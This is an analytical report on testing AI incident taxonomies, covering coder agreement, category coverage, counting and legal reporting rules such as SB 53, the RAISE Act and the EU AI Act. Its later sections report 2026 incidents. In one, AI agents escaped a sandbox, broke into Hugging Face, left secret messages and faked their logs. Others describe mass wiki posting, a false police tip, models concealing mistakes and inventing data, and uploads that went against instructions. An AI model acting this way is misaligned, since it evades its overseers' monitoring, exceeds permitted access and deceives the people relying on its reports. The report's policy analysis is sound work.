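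MIT could reduce this problem with the data it already has by comparing each model's answers with each reviewer's original answers. Comparing the reviewers' original answers with the consensus would be less fair to the models, since the reviewers wrote the consensus. Ideally, other experts would produce the reference labels.

Expert agreement on severity is also too low to be a useful target for a model. Two experts reached a weighted kappa of only 0.31, which may mean that the scale is unclear or that the reports lack the necessary facts. A model can't solve either problem. Applying one interpretation to every incident makes the counts more consistent, but someone with another reasonable interpretation could get very different counts.

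MIT acknowledges many of these limits. It notes that, for classifications with one rating per incident, changing a single label moves the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points, and it treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. It calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with more incidents. It also plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking the tracker, because it developed the new prompt on the test sample. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the models are comparable to humans in accuracy.

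The larger study does not seem to have been published yet. MIT says on its severity scale page that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article is "forthcoming". MIT's *incident timeline* had the same sentence before the pilot report came out, so the article may be the pilot report.

### Models compared with individual coders

In their study of responses to AI incidents, Popchanovska and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a much larger sample. They compared GPT-5-mini's labels for 300 records with those of each of two human annotators separately. Neither annotator saw the model's labels or the other's.

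| Comparison | Jaccard index | Kappa | Identical sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 81 of 300 |
| Model and annotator 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 145 of 300 |
| Model and annotator 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 165 of 300 |

The model agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. The published totals imply that annotator 1 assigned 1,083 labels, the model assigned 1,100, and annotator 2 assigned 1,265. Annotator 2 chose 96% of the labels that the model chose, plus 206 that the model did not. Much of the disagreement between the two people therefore came from annotator 2 applying more labels, rather than from different ideas about what had happened.

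This is good evidence that the model interprets the category names much as people do. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that its labels are good enough for totals over thousands of records. That seems reasonable for most categories, but less so for "denial and defensive-based actions", which they added themselves. The model and annotator 1 agreed on 15 records in this category and disagreed on 27, for a kappa of 0.48.

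The model did have an advantage, because it had written the extracts that the annotators classified. The choice of records probably helped it too, because Popchanovska and colleagues sampled them according to the model's labels. Records in which the model had overlooked a rare type of response were much less likely to be sampled than records in which it had found one, so the annotators had fewer chances to notice its omissions.

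In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also treated the model as one coder among several. The coders decided whether an incident matched a precise question, such as how many incidents with self-driving cars involved injury or property damage. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the human coders judged separately whether the incident had the right subject and the right kind of event, answering "true", "false" or "indeterminate". An incident was a full match if both answers were "true". Three people coded the incidents for the question about cars, and four coded those for a question about chatbots and self-harm.

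| Question | Judgement | Average kappa between people | Average kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars | Event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did better than the people on full matches, but clearly worse at identifying the relevant events involving cars. Both results are possible because a full match does not depend on the difference between "false" and "indeterminate". The model was prompted to prefer "indeterminate" when in doubt, so it may often have given that answer where people answered "false". Those disagreements would matter to someone using the uncertain cases to decide which incidents to investigate further.

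Mengesha and colleagues call their comparison of the model with people a sanity check, not a test of whether the two are equivalent. Each question has only three or four pairings of the model with a person, and the model coded each sample once. In one of the chatbot pairings kappa was 1.0, which made them suspect that the person had somehow seen the model's labels. If their average kappa of 0.81 includes this pairing, the other three average about 0.75, which is still higher than the kappa between people.

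ChatGPT did worse with the security taxonomy. Its agreement with human coders was around 0.55, well below the 0.71 that Bieringer and colleagues reached among themselves, and they concluded that language models should only assist people. They do not say which version of ChatGPT they used, so it is hard to know whether the result applies to current models. Their taxonomy also allows open-ended answers, which gives a model more ways to differ from a person than a fixed list does.

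### Consistency and shared mistakes

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. A program that labelled every incident "post-deployment", for example, would be perfectly consistent but would mislabel every exception. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure how often it repeated its own rating. Opus 4.6 had the highest average self-consistency, at 94%, and Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that beat the human baseline for severity by the widest margins.

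A model's self-consistency still matters for measuring trends, because if many of its labels change each time it runs, a category can grow or shrink without any change in the incidents. Running the model several times and taking the most common answer reduces this random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Replacing the model can also create a false trend, because the new one may apply a category differently. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model and prompts, which avoids mixing labels from two models in one series. This is an advantage over human coders, who could hardly reread more than a thousand incidents whenever a definition changed.

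Using several different models seems like a better safeguard, provided they make different mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), for instance, had three models vote on each incident. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

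Shared mistakes make unanimous votes misleading. If three models each answered a yes-or-no question correctly for about 80% of incidents, and their mistakes were independent, their unanimous answers would be right about 98% of the time. That would fall to about 80% if their mistakes were identical, because they would then agree on every incident, including the ones they got wrong.

The models are likely to share some mistakes. Developers train them on much of the same public text, sometimes on other models' output, and often use similar methods to teach them which answers people prefer. The models might therefore share an assumption about, say, what counts as a high-risk use of AI. The tracker also gives them the same prompt, so an ambiguous definition can mislead all of them.

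The four models that scored below zero on EU risk level came from three companies, which suggests a common difficulty but does not show that they gave the same wrong answers. Across all the models and prompts MIT tested, 57% of the incorrect risk ratings were too low and 43% were too high, so the models did not simply share a strong tendency to exaggerate or understate the risk.

To investigate whether language models mislabel the same incidents, MIT could publish every model's label for every incident. If two models each mislabel 20% of incidents and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on the same incident 4% of the time. If both are wrong on the same incident 15% of the time, the second model adds little as a check on the first.

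Even this test would miss mistakes the models share with the people who wrote the reference labels. If a news article gives the wrong cause, everyone who relies on it may choose the same wrong label. For incidents such as the Uber crash, where federal investigators established much of what happened, researchers could base the reference labels on the official findings and give the coders only the early news reports.

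## Whether the categories cover what is reported

Coders can agree perfectly about an incident that no category really fits. If a taxonomy has nothing on cloned voices and two coders both file a voice-clone scam under "other", kappa counts that as agreement. Coverage therefore needs tests of its own:

| What to check | Sign of a problem | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual category | Many incidents are under "other" | The reports are too thin to classify |
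| Poor fits | The incidents in a category have little in common | Coders misread the definition |
| Unused categories | A category stays empty for years | The harm happens, but nobody reports it |
| New categories | Each new batch of incidents needs more of them | The designers keep making finer distinctions |

The share of incidents labelled "other" is the easiest measure of coverage to calculate, but a designer can reduce it to zero by making another category vaguer. Finding incidents that fit their category poorly takes more work. Coders can mark each label as a good or bad fit, or someone can read a random sample from the largest category and try to say what the incidents have in common. Testing whether new incidents need new categories requires incidents that the designers did not use to write the list.

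### A perfect fit at a Dutch hospital

De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, applied the ICPS to 736 incident reports from staff, 235 patient complaints and 44 avoidable adverse events at a 700-bed academic hospital in the Netherlands. A committee had found the adverse events by reviewing the files of 744 patients who died. Every incident fitted at least one of the 13 incident types, and all 13 were used.

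The sources nevertheless described very different problems. To compare two of them, the team used a proportional similarity index, which takes the smaller of the two sources' shares for each category and adds these up. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Staff reports scored only 0.32 against complaints and 0.31 against the death reviews. The subcategories show where staff reports and complaints differed:

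| Problem | Staff reports | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsiderate, rude or inappropriate behaviour | 0.3% | 22.2% |
| Procedure or treatment | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Diagnosis or assessment | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| Waiting lists | 0% | 6.3% |
| General care | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Availability of beds or services | 0.2% | 5.9% |

In the death reviews, 16% of the classified problems concerned diagnosis. That is about eight diagnostic problems from 44 patients, roughly as many as staff reported in a whole year. De Feijter and colleagues suggest that doctors may not discover a wrong diagnosis until much later, or may see no point in reporting one they already know about.

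A designer who had only the staff reports might have deleted "waiting lists" as unused, even though about 21 complaints belonged there. It is worth checking a different source before deleting any category.

The perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the types are so broad. "Clinical process or procedure" includes both a missed diagnosis and a postponed operation, which probably need different remedies. Almost any mistake in patient care seems to fit there or under one of the other types. The team had also removed 59 complaints that were not directly about care, such as those about billing. The most useful differences between the sources appeared in the subcategories, so coverage should be tested at that level.

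*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) fitted all 133 incidents it took from the AIID into nine domains. But 81 were under "misuse", which covers deepfakes, disinformation, attacks on chatbots and employees' unauthorised use of AI tools. Another 36 were under "unreliable outputs", and six of the nine domains shared just nine incidents. Two incidents picked at random would be in the same domain about 44% of the time.

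Huwyler mentions no second coder and contradicts these counts elsewhere in the paper by naming unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures. The taxonomy divides its domains into more than 50 specific threats, and counts at that level would be a much better test.

Broad categories are a problem in larger datasets too. In *RiskNet* (2026), a collection of AI incidents from the news, the most common subdomain is "lack of capability or robustness", with 20% of incidents. The MIT subdomain that includes the Uber crash has the same name. The label fits almost any system that does its job badly, so nobody could tell from a rise in the count what to fix.

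### Software failures in hospitals

Hospital software is the closest healthcare parallel to AI, because one faulty system can affect many patients and the harm often depends on how people use it. The ICPS has a type for medical devices and equipment, which covers both computer malfunctions and broken surgical tools. Its developers did not have health information technology in mind, according to Jabin, Steen and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden*. The health service in England alone records about 50,000 incidents of this type a year, and *The need for a refined classification system and national incident reporting system* describes picking out the software failures from so many as impractical.

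*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) argues that better categories cannot completely solve this kind of problem. In Jabin's example, a doctor orders a drug through software that lets the same order go through twice, and someone notices before the patient is harmed. Depending on the taxonomy, a coder could call this a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow problem or a design fault. Each label may be correct, but none shows how the software and the doctor's way of working combined to cause the duplicate.

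Classification can also lose other information. The record usually describes the moment someone noticed the duplicate, not the earlier decisions about how to set up the software. If ten wards have the same settings, their duplicates may look like ten unrelated incidents. A category such as "use error" puts the responsibility on the doctor even if the design made the mistake likely.

Jabin offers no new data, and some of these losses seem avoidable. A database can give one incident several labels, link the ten wards' reports and record when the hospital changed its settings. Jabin accepts that such features help, but replies that classification still has to turn a complicated process into discrete, comparable units. Counting anything requires that. Finding out how much a particular taxonomy loses requires testing it on real reports.

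In *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* (2021), Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues tried to classify 501 reports from the six months after a Finnish university hospital began introducing a new record system. They started with eight main classes from an existing tool and had 13 after seven rounds of testing and revision.

Palojoki and colleagues could not classify 74 of the reports (15%), mainly because the descriptions had too little detail. They put another 89 into a new class for problems with the software's medication section, because they could not identify the root causes. This class records where a problem appeared but not what went wrong, and they describe it as a compromise. Another 27 reports were "unspecified" documentation problems. Arguably, all 190 of these reports (38%) lack an informative category.

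One subcategory, unplanned downtime, had no reports. The team thinks this is because the hospital had learned from introducing earlier systems. That may be right, but six months without a report at one hospital would be a poor reason to delete the subcategory, since a rare outage could affect every patient there.

### When the report is at fault

Some of those 190 reports would have been hard to classify under any taxonomy. The Swedish study shows how much a report with too little detail can distort the results even when the right category exists. Jabin, Steen and colleagues classified 37 software incidents twice, first from the health worker's description and then from the manufacturer's conclusions after an investigation. They assigned a different type of problem the second time in 22 of the 33 incidents they could compare. In the other four, the manufacturer's account was missing or inadequate.

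Before the investigations, the most common label was "no output", which describes what the user saw. Afterwards it was "system configuration", which describes a cause. Both labels were in the taxonomy from the start, but the health workers did not know enough about the software to identify the cause.

The usual checks would not have revealed this. The two coders agreed closely on the original descriptions, with a kappa of 0.87 for the main type of problem. Eight incidents changed from a technical to a human cause, and seven changed from a human cause to a technical one or to both, so the totals would have shown little of the change. A manufacturer may prefer to blame a hospital's staff or settings, so its conclusions are not always right. But coders who work from early news reports about AI know about as little as the Swedish health workers did.

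Taxonomies would work better if they replaced the single "other" category with two labels, one for incidents that fit no category and one for reports that lack the detail needed to classify them. The designers should revise the taxonomy if many incidents get the first label, and they need better reports if many get the second.

### What generative AI added

Many AI taxonomies have had little testing on real incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, list 14 earlier taxonomies of AI risks and harms. Nine of them came from sources such as published research, policies and expert opinion. The developers of the other five used incidents, but usually not many:

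| Taxonomy | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Harms from speech generators | 35 |
| AIAAIC's harm taxonomy | 39 |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | 41 |
| CSET's harm taxonomy | About 100 |
| AI privacy risks | 321 |

A kind of harm that occurs in 2% of incidents has a 44% chance of being absent from a random sample of 41.

Li and colleagues combined the harms from several earlier taxonomies and checked whether they covered 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. They needed to add only one harm, "overburdening ecosystems", in which AI-generated material floods a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission portals because AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the editors.

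This is good evidence that the earlier lists, taken together, cover most of the harms in public reports, but it does not show that any one of them would have done so alone. The coders recorded at most two harms per incident and chose the most severe, so they could have missed a milder harm that was not on any of the lists.

The list of causes needed much more work. Li and colleagues started with a taxonomy of engineering failures, but in many incidents the AI did what its user wanted and the user was at fault. So they added causes such as malicious use, which applied to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause.

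Li and colleagues' published taxonomy has no empty categories because they left out every harm and cause they had not used, though the full codebook still includes them. They also revised their categories on the same 499 incidents that they then counted, so a further test would be to classify incidents from after the study.

Taxonomies based on published research can miss what is obvious in real cases. MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks had 23 subcategories, based on 831 measures from 13 published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues had to add nine more subcategories to study responses to actual incidents. These include denial and other defensive reactions, which a framework of recommended measures is unlikely to cover.

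### Entries that may not be AI incidents

An incident can also fit badly because it does not belong in the database. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, question three entries in the AIAAIC Repository:

- smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre
- industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre
- a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models

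They argue that no AI application caused the smog or the waste, and that the lawsuit may not meet the OECD's definition of an AI incident.

The objection to including the lawsuit is weak. The OECD's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, covers the development of AI systems as well as their use, and it mentions breaches of intellectual property law. If the allegations are true, the case could qualify. The definition also includes indirect harm to the environment, so the smog could arguably qualify too. Since the AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents, a doubtful entry is not necessarily a mistake.

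Still, anyone measuring coverage first needs to decide whether such cases belong in the database. Removing all three entries would reduce the number of incidents that do not fit a taxonomy of AI malfunctions from three to zero, without any change to its categories. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits to check whether entries meet a database's own criteria.

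GMF has a similar problem because it classifies technical failures, while the AIID also includes deepfakes made with software that worked as intended. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* suggests that annotators need not apply GMF to such incidents. This is sensible, but it means GMF's coverage is a share of technical failures rather than of the whole database. When the paper came out in 2024, 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents had GMF labels.

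### Harms that never reach the database

A taxonomy cannot make up for missing reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains why the AIID is neither complete nor representative. The media prefer surprising or controversial stories, people submit only a very small fraction of those stories to the database, and nearly all the submissions are in English. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases that depend on the media also give too much weight to large, English-speaking AI companies.

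Gradual harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely leads to an event that someone would report. None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. People may also hide what happened. Li and colleagues expect few reports of students and employees using AI without permission, even if the practice is common.

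Mengesha and colleagues show how large the gap between reported and estimated cases can be. They studied how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support. For 2025, a language model found 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor of news reports. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, only three individual cases remained. But from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, they estimated about 4 million such conversations.

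These numbers measure different things, since the three cases involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, whereas many of the 4 million conversations may have had no serious consequences. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots responded much as ChatGPT did. But even if the estimate is 100 times too high, the monitor contains almost none of the relevant conversations.

More detailed categories for self-harm would not help with this. Compulsory reporting might not either, since the legal definitions so far focus on serious events. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies, which could do for AI what complaints and death reviews did for the Dutch hospital.

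Gaps in reporting also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that the AIID receives more reports when AI gets more public attention, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A category could therefore shrink because journalists have lost interest in it.

### One incident or many

An AI system can fail in the same way thousands of times, so editors must decide what to count as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The database has a single entry for the scandal, but an editor could reasonably treat each family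 as a separate incident.

In other cases, editors have little choice but to group accidents together because the sources lack the details needed to separate them. Some reports about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, for example, group many accidents this way. The AIID's editors have proposed recording repeated failures as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems.

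A coverage figure can depend heavily on whether repeated failures are counted once or every time they occur. Suppose a taxonomy has categories that fit 95 incidents, each with a different cause, but none that fits a 96th kind of failure that has happened 20 times. The share that does not fit is about 1% if editors count that failure once and 17% if they count every occurrence. It would be best to publish both figures, because the lower one measures how many kinds of failure the designers missed and the higher one measures how often those failures occur.

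Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the AIID for their study of chatbots and self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. But some entries describe many harms, so they had a language model estimate the number in each. The estimated number of harms rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, at least a 5,000-fold increase.

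Two entries account for almost all of this increase. One is about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other is an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe what happened to a particular person, and three are about safety tests. Such counts would be much easier to interpret if a database labelled each entry as a single event, a repeated failure, a test or a general summary.

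### When categories go out of date

Categories tied to a particular technology can stop being useful. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that predates the transformer. *Preliminary Exploration of Main Elements for Systematic Classification Development* describes a similar problem with an earlier taxonomy of computer-related incidents in healthcare, which needed more work when researchers tested it where all health records were electronic. Palojoki and colleagues also concluded that the types of error change as record systems mature.

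Categories of harm seem to last longer than categories of cause. Li and colleagues needed only one new category of harm to cover generative AI, but they had to add and rewrite many causes. They replaced a general category for implementation failures with more specific ones such as "hallucination", in which a system presents false information as fact. Some of these changes were needed only because their original list was limited to engineering failures. But injury remains a usable category whatever technology caused it, while "hallucination" would be of little use for classifying the Uber crash.

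Revising the categories can make it impossible to compare one year with the next. Palojoki and colleagues, for example, separated workflow problems from usability problems while developing their taxonomy, and counted 73 usability problems and 33 workflow problems in the final version. If all 106 would have counted as usability problems before the split, someone comparing the two versions would see usability problems fall by 31%, even though the reports were the same.

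Adding the two new categories together easily corrects for a simple split. But if a revision changes a definition so that some incidents leave a category and others enter it, someone has to either reclassify the old reports, as MIT plans to do with its language model, or classify one sample under both versions and use the difference to adjust the older counts. Using a sample takes less work, but the adjustment may be wrong for years with a different mix of incidents. Both methods require the database to keep the original reports and record which version of the taxonomy each label came from.

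New categories can also make an old harm look new. If coders began using "overburdening ecosystems" in 2025 and did not recode earlier incidents, the counts would show no cases in 2023, when AI-generated submissions were already overwhelming magazine editors.

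## Reporting rules tested by the AI incidents of 2026

Most incident taxonomies sort events that someone has already reported. A legal definition of a reportable incident applies earlier, because it determines which events a company has to report. It also lacks the "other" category that a database uses for incidents that fit nowhere else, where a researcher can find them later. As a result, there may be no record of an event that meets none of the law's triggers.

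Two events involving OpenAI in 2026, one clearly serious and the other mostly strange, are good test cases for reporting rules. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things outside the company that nobody had told them to do.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

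- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

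"Catastrophic risk" also has a high threshold. It means a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Therefore, only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is harmed.

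New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that its deadline is much shorter than California's.

The European Union has two relevant sets of rules. Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that develop models like the one behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes two of the code's reporting categories.

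| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours |
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| Article 73 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
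| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

None of these reports is public. California exempts them from its public records law and will instead publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027.

The reports may not give researchers much to classify either. California's form has to include the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The insurance publisher IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A developer who is unsure whether an event qualifies has no obvious way to report it, and the list doesn't include the cause.

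### When the clock starts

A deadline also depends on when the counting begins. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On that wording, a company could spend two months deciding how to classify an event without missing the deadline.

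A long time can pass between an incident and its discovery. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the incident, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does nothing to shorten that period.

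Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the isolated environment or break into another company.

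Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. The agents had reached a limited amount of private data, and there were no reports of deaths or injuries.

A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local reported. Three of the law's four categories clearly do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

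The fourth category, deception, is harder to rule out. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to Mission Local's summary of its findings, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

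The behaviour would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law lists both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control as dangerous conduct, but someone has to judge whether this episode showed that a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage had become materially more likely. Two careful officials could easily disagree, and no one seems to have tested whether they would.

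New York's law would probably lead to the same result, since it has the same definition. An earlier New York bill might have led to a different one. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported that the bill required companies to report hacking incidents even if they had only the potential for serious harm, whereas California's legislators had limited their provision to physical harm. The gap in California's law is therefore at least partly deliberate.

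Article 73 would probably not apply to models in an internal test, because it covers high-risk systems already on the EU market. The EU code fits much better, because breaking into another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### The German wiki

In the other event, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Mission Local, citing Reuters, dates this to May. OpenAI confirmed it only after it became public, and Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

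The Next Web points out that the wiki event fits neither of the code's two categories cleanly. There was no obvious security breach, and it is hard to say who suffered serious harm. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover it either.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Wiki posts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to the state, though the deception category is arguable | Not covered |
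| RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Probably the same result | Probably the same result |
| Article 73 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU code | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | No clear category |

How the wiki incident is classified depends partly on how it is described. Mission Local says that agents "hijacked" a website, which suggests a security breach. The Next Web describes agents filling a disused wiki with posts, which sounds more like spam. Knowing whether the agents bypassed any access controls would help settle this, but a company has to find out such facts before it can classify an event, and it has less reason to investigate an event it does not expect to report.

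OpenAI's own classification also affected how it handled each incident. The company treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and followed the usual procedure. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, and said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web agrees there is a gap, but notes that OpenAI had signed a code with reporting deadlines.

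### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its own standard for reporting misalignment on 16 September. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes misalignment as a model's goals or actions diverging from human intentions and values. That definition is far broader than any of the legal triggers because it requires neither harm nor a security breach.

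Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Time to public disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually for complex cases involving third parties | Longer |

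OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain, and that it may publish a first notice before an investigation is complete. Legal and security obligations can delay the details. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been on the slowest track, so outsiders may wait longest to learn about the cases that matter most to them.

The company published six reports at the same time:

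- An unreleased model inserted instructions into its own summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from developers.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched public code for exposed credentials, and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites without asking the user.
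- Models in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

The framework has already made public some events that no law seems to have required anyone to disclose. But "misalignment" is a broad category. Inventing earnings figures and uploading a private file need different remedies, and no one could tell from a combined count which problem was growing. The total of six also counts reports rather than events, since the first report covers 27 summaries and the fourth covers uploads in October and January.

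*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points to a more basic problem: companies decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI's framework doesn't change this. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership, but according to Reuters, senior leadership knew about the wiki for weeks.

Outsiders also cannot tell a company that has few incidents from one that defines misalignment narrowly. If OpenAI published 20 reports next year and a competitor published two, OpenAI might have less reliable models, better monitoring or a lower bar for disclosure. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

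### What federal bodies have asked for

The federal government has since asked for much more than the state laws require, but so far these are mostly requests. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for advanced AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules) and other problems. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's earlier article, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and its first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

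The most useful definitions for a taxonomy come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something "significant" that nobody instructed it to do and, in doing so, breaches its operator's rules or safeguards. The definition does not require harm to an outsider.

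The agencies classify an event as a control incident when the AI system is the source of the problem, and as a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The Hugging Face breach, for example, was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The wiki posts were probably a control incident too, if OpenAI had not authorised the agents to post there, so the definition of a control incident comes closer to covering both events than any of the binding rules.

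The definition also distinguishes incidents by cause. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as uninstructed. The distinction is sensible because an agent that obeys the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that acts on its own. But it may be hard to apply on the first day, when nobody yet knows why the agent acted as it did.

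The word "significant" is the weak point, because the agencies tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores and leave common severity scores for future work. Until those exist, two companies could follow the guidance faithfully and report very different events. The October guidance leaves even more to judgement by also covering near misses, which it defines as events that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

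In November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item by the software company Emergent. The task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

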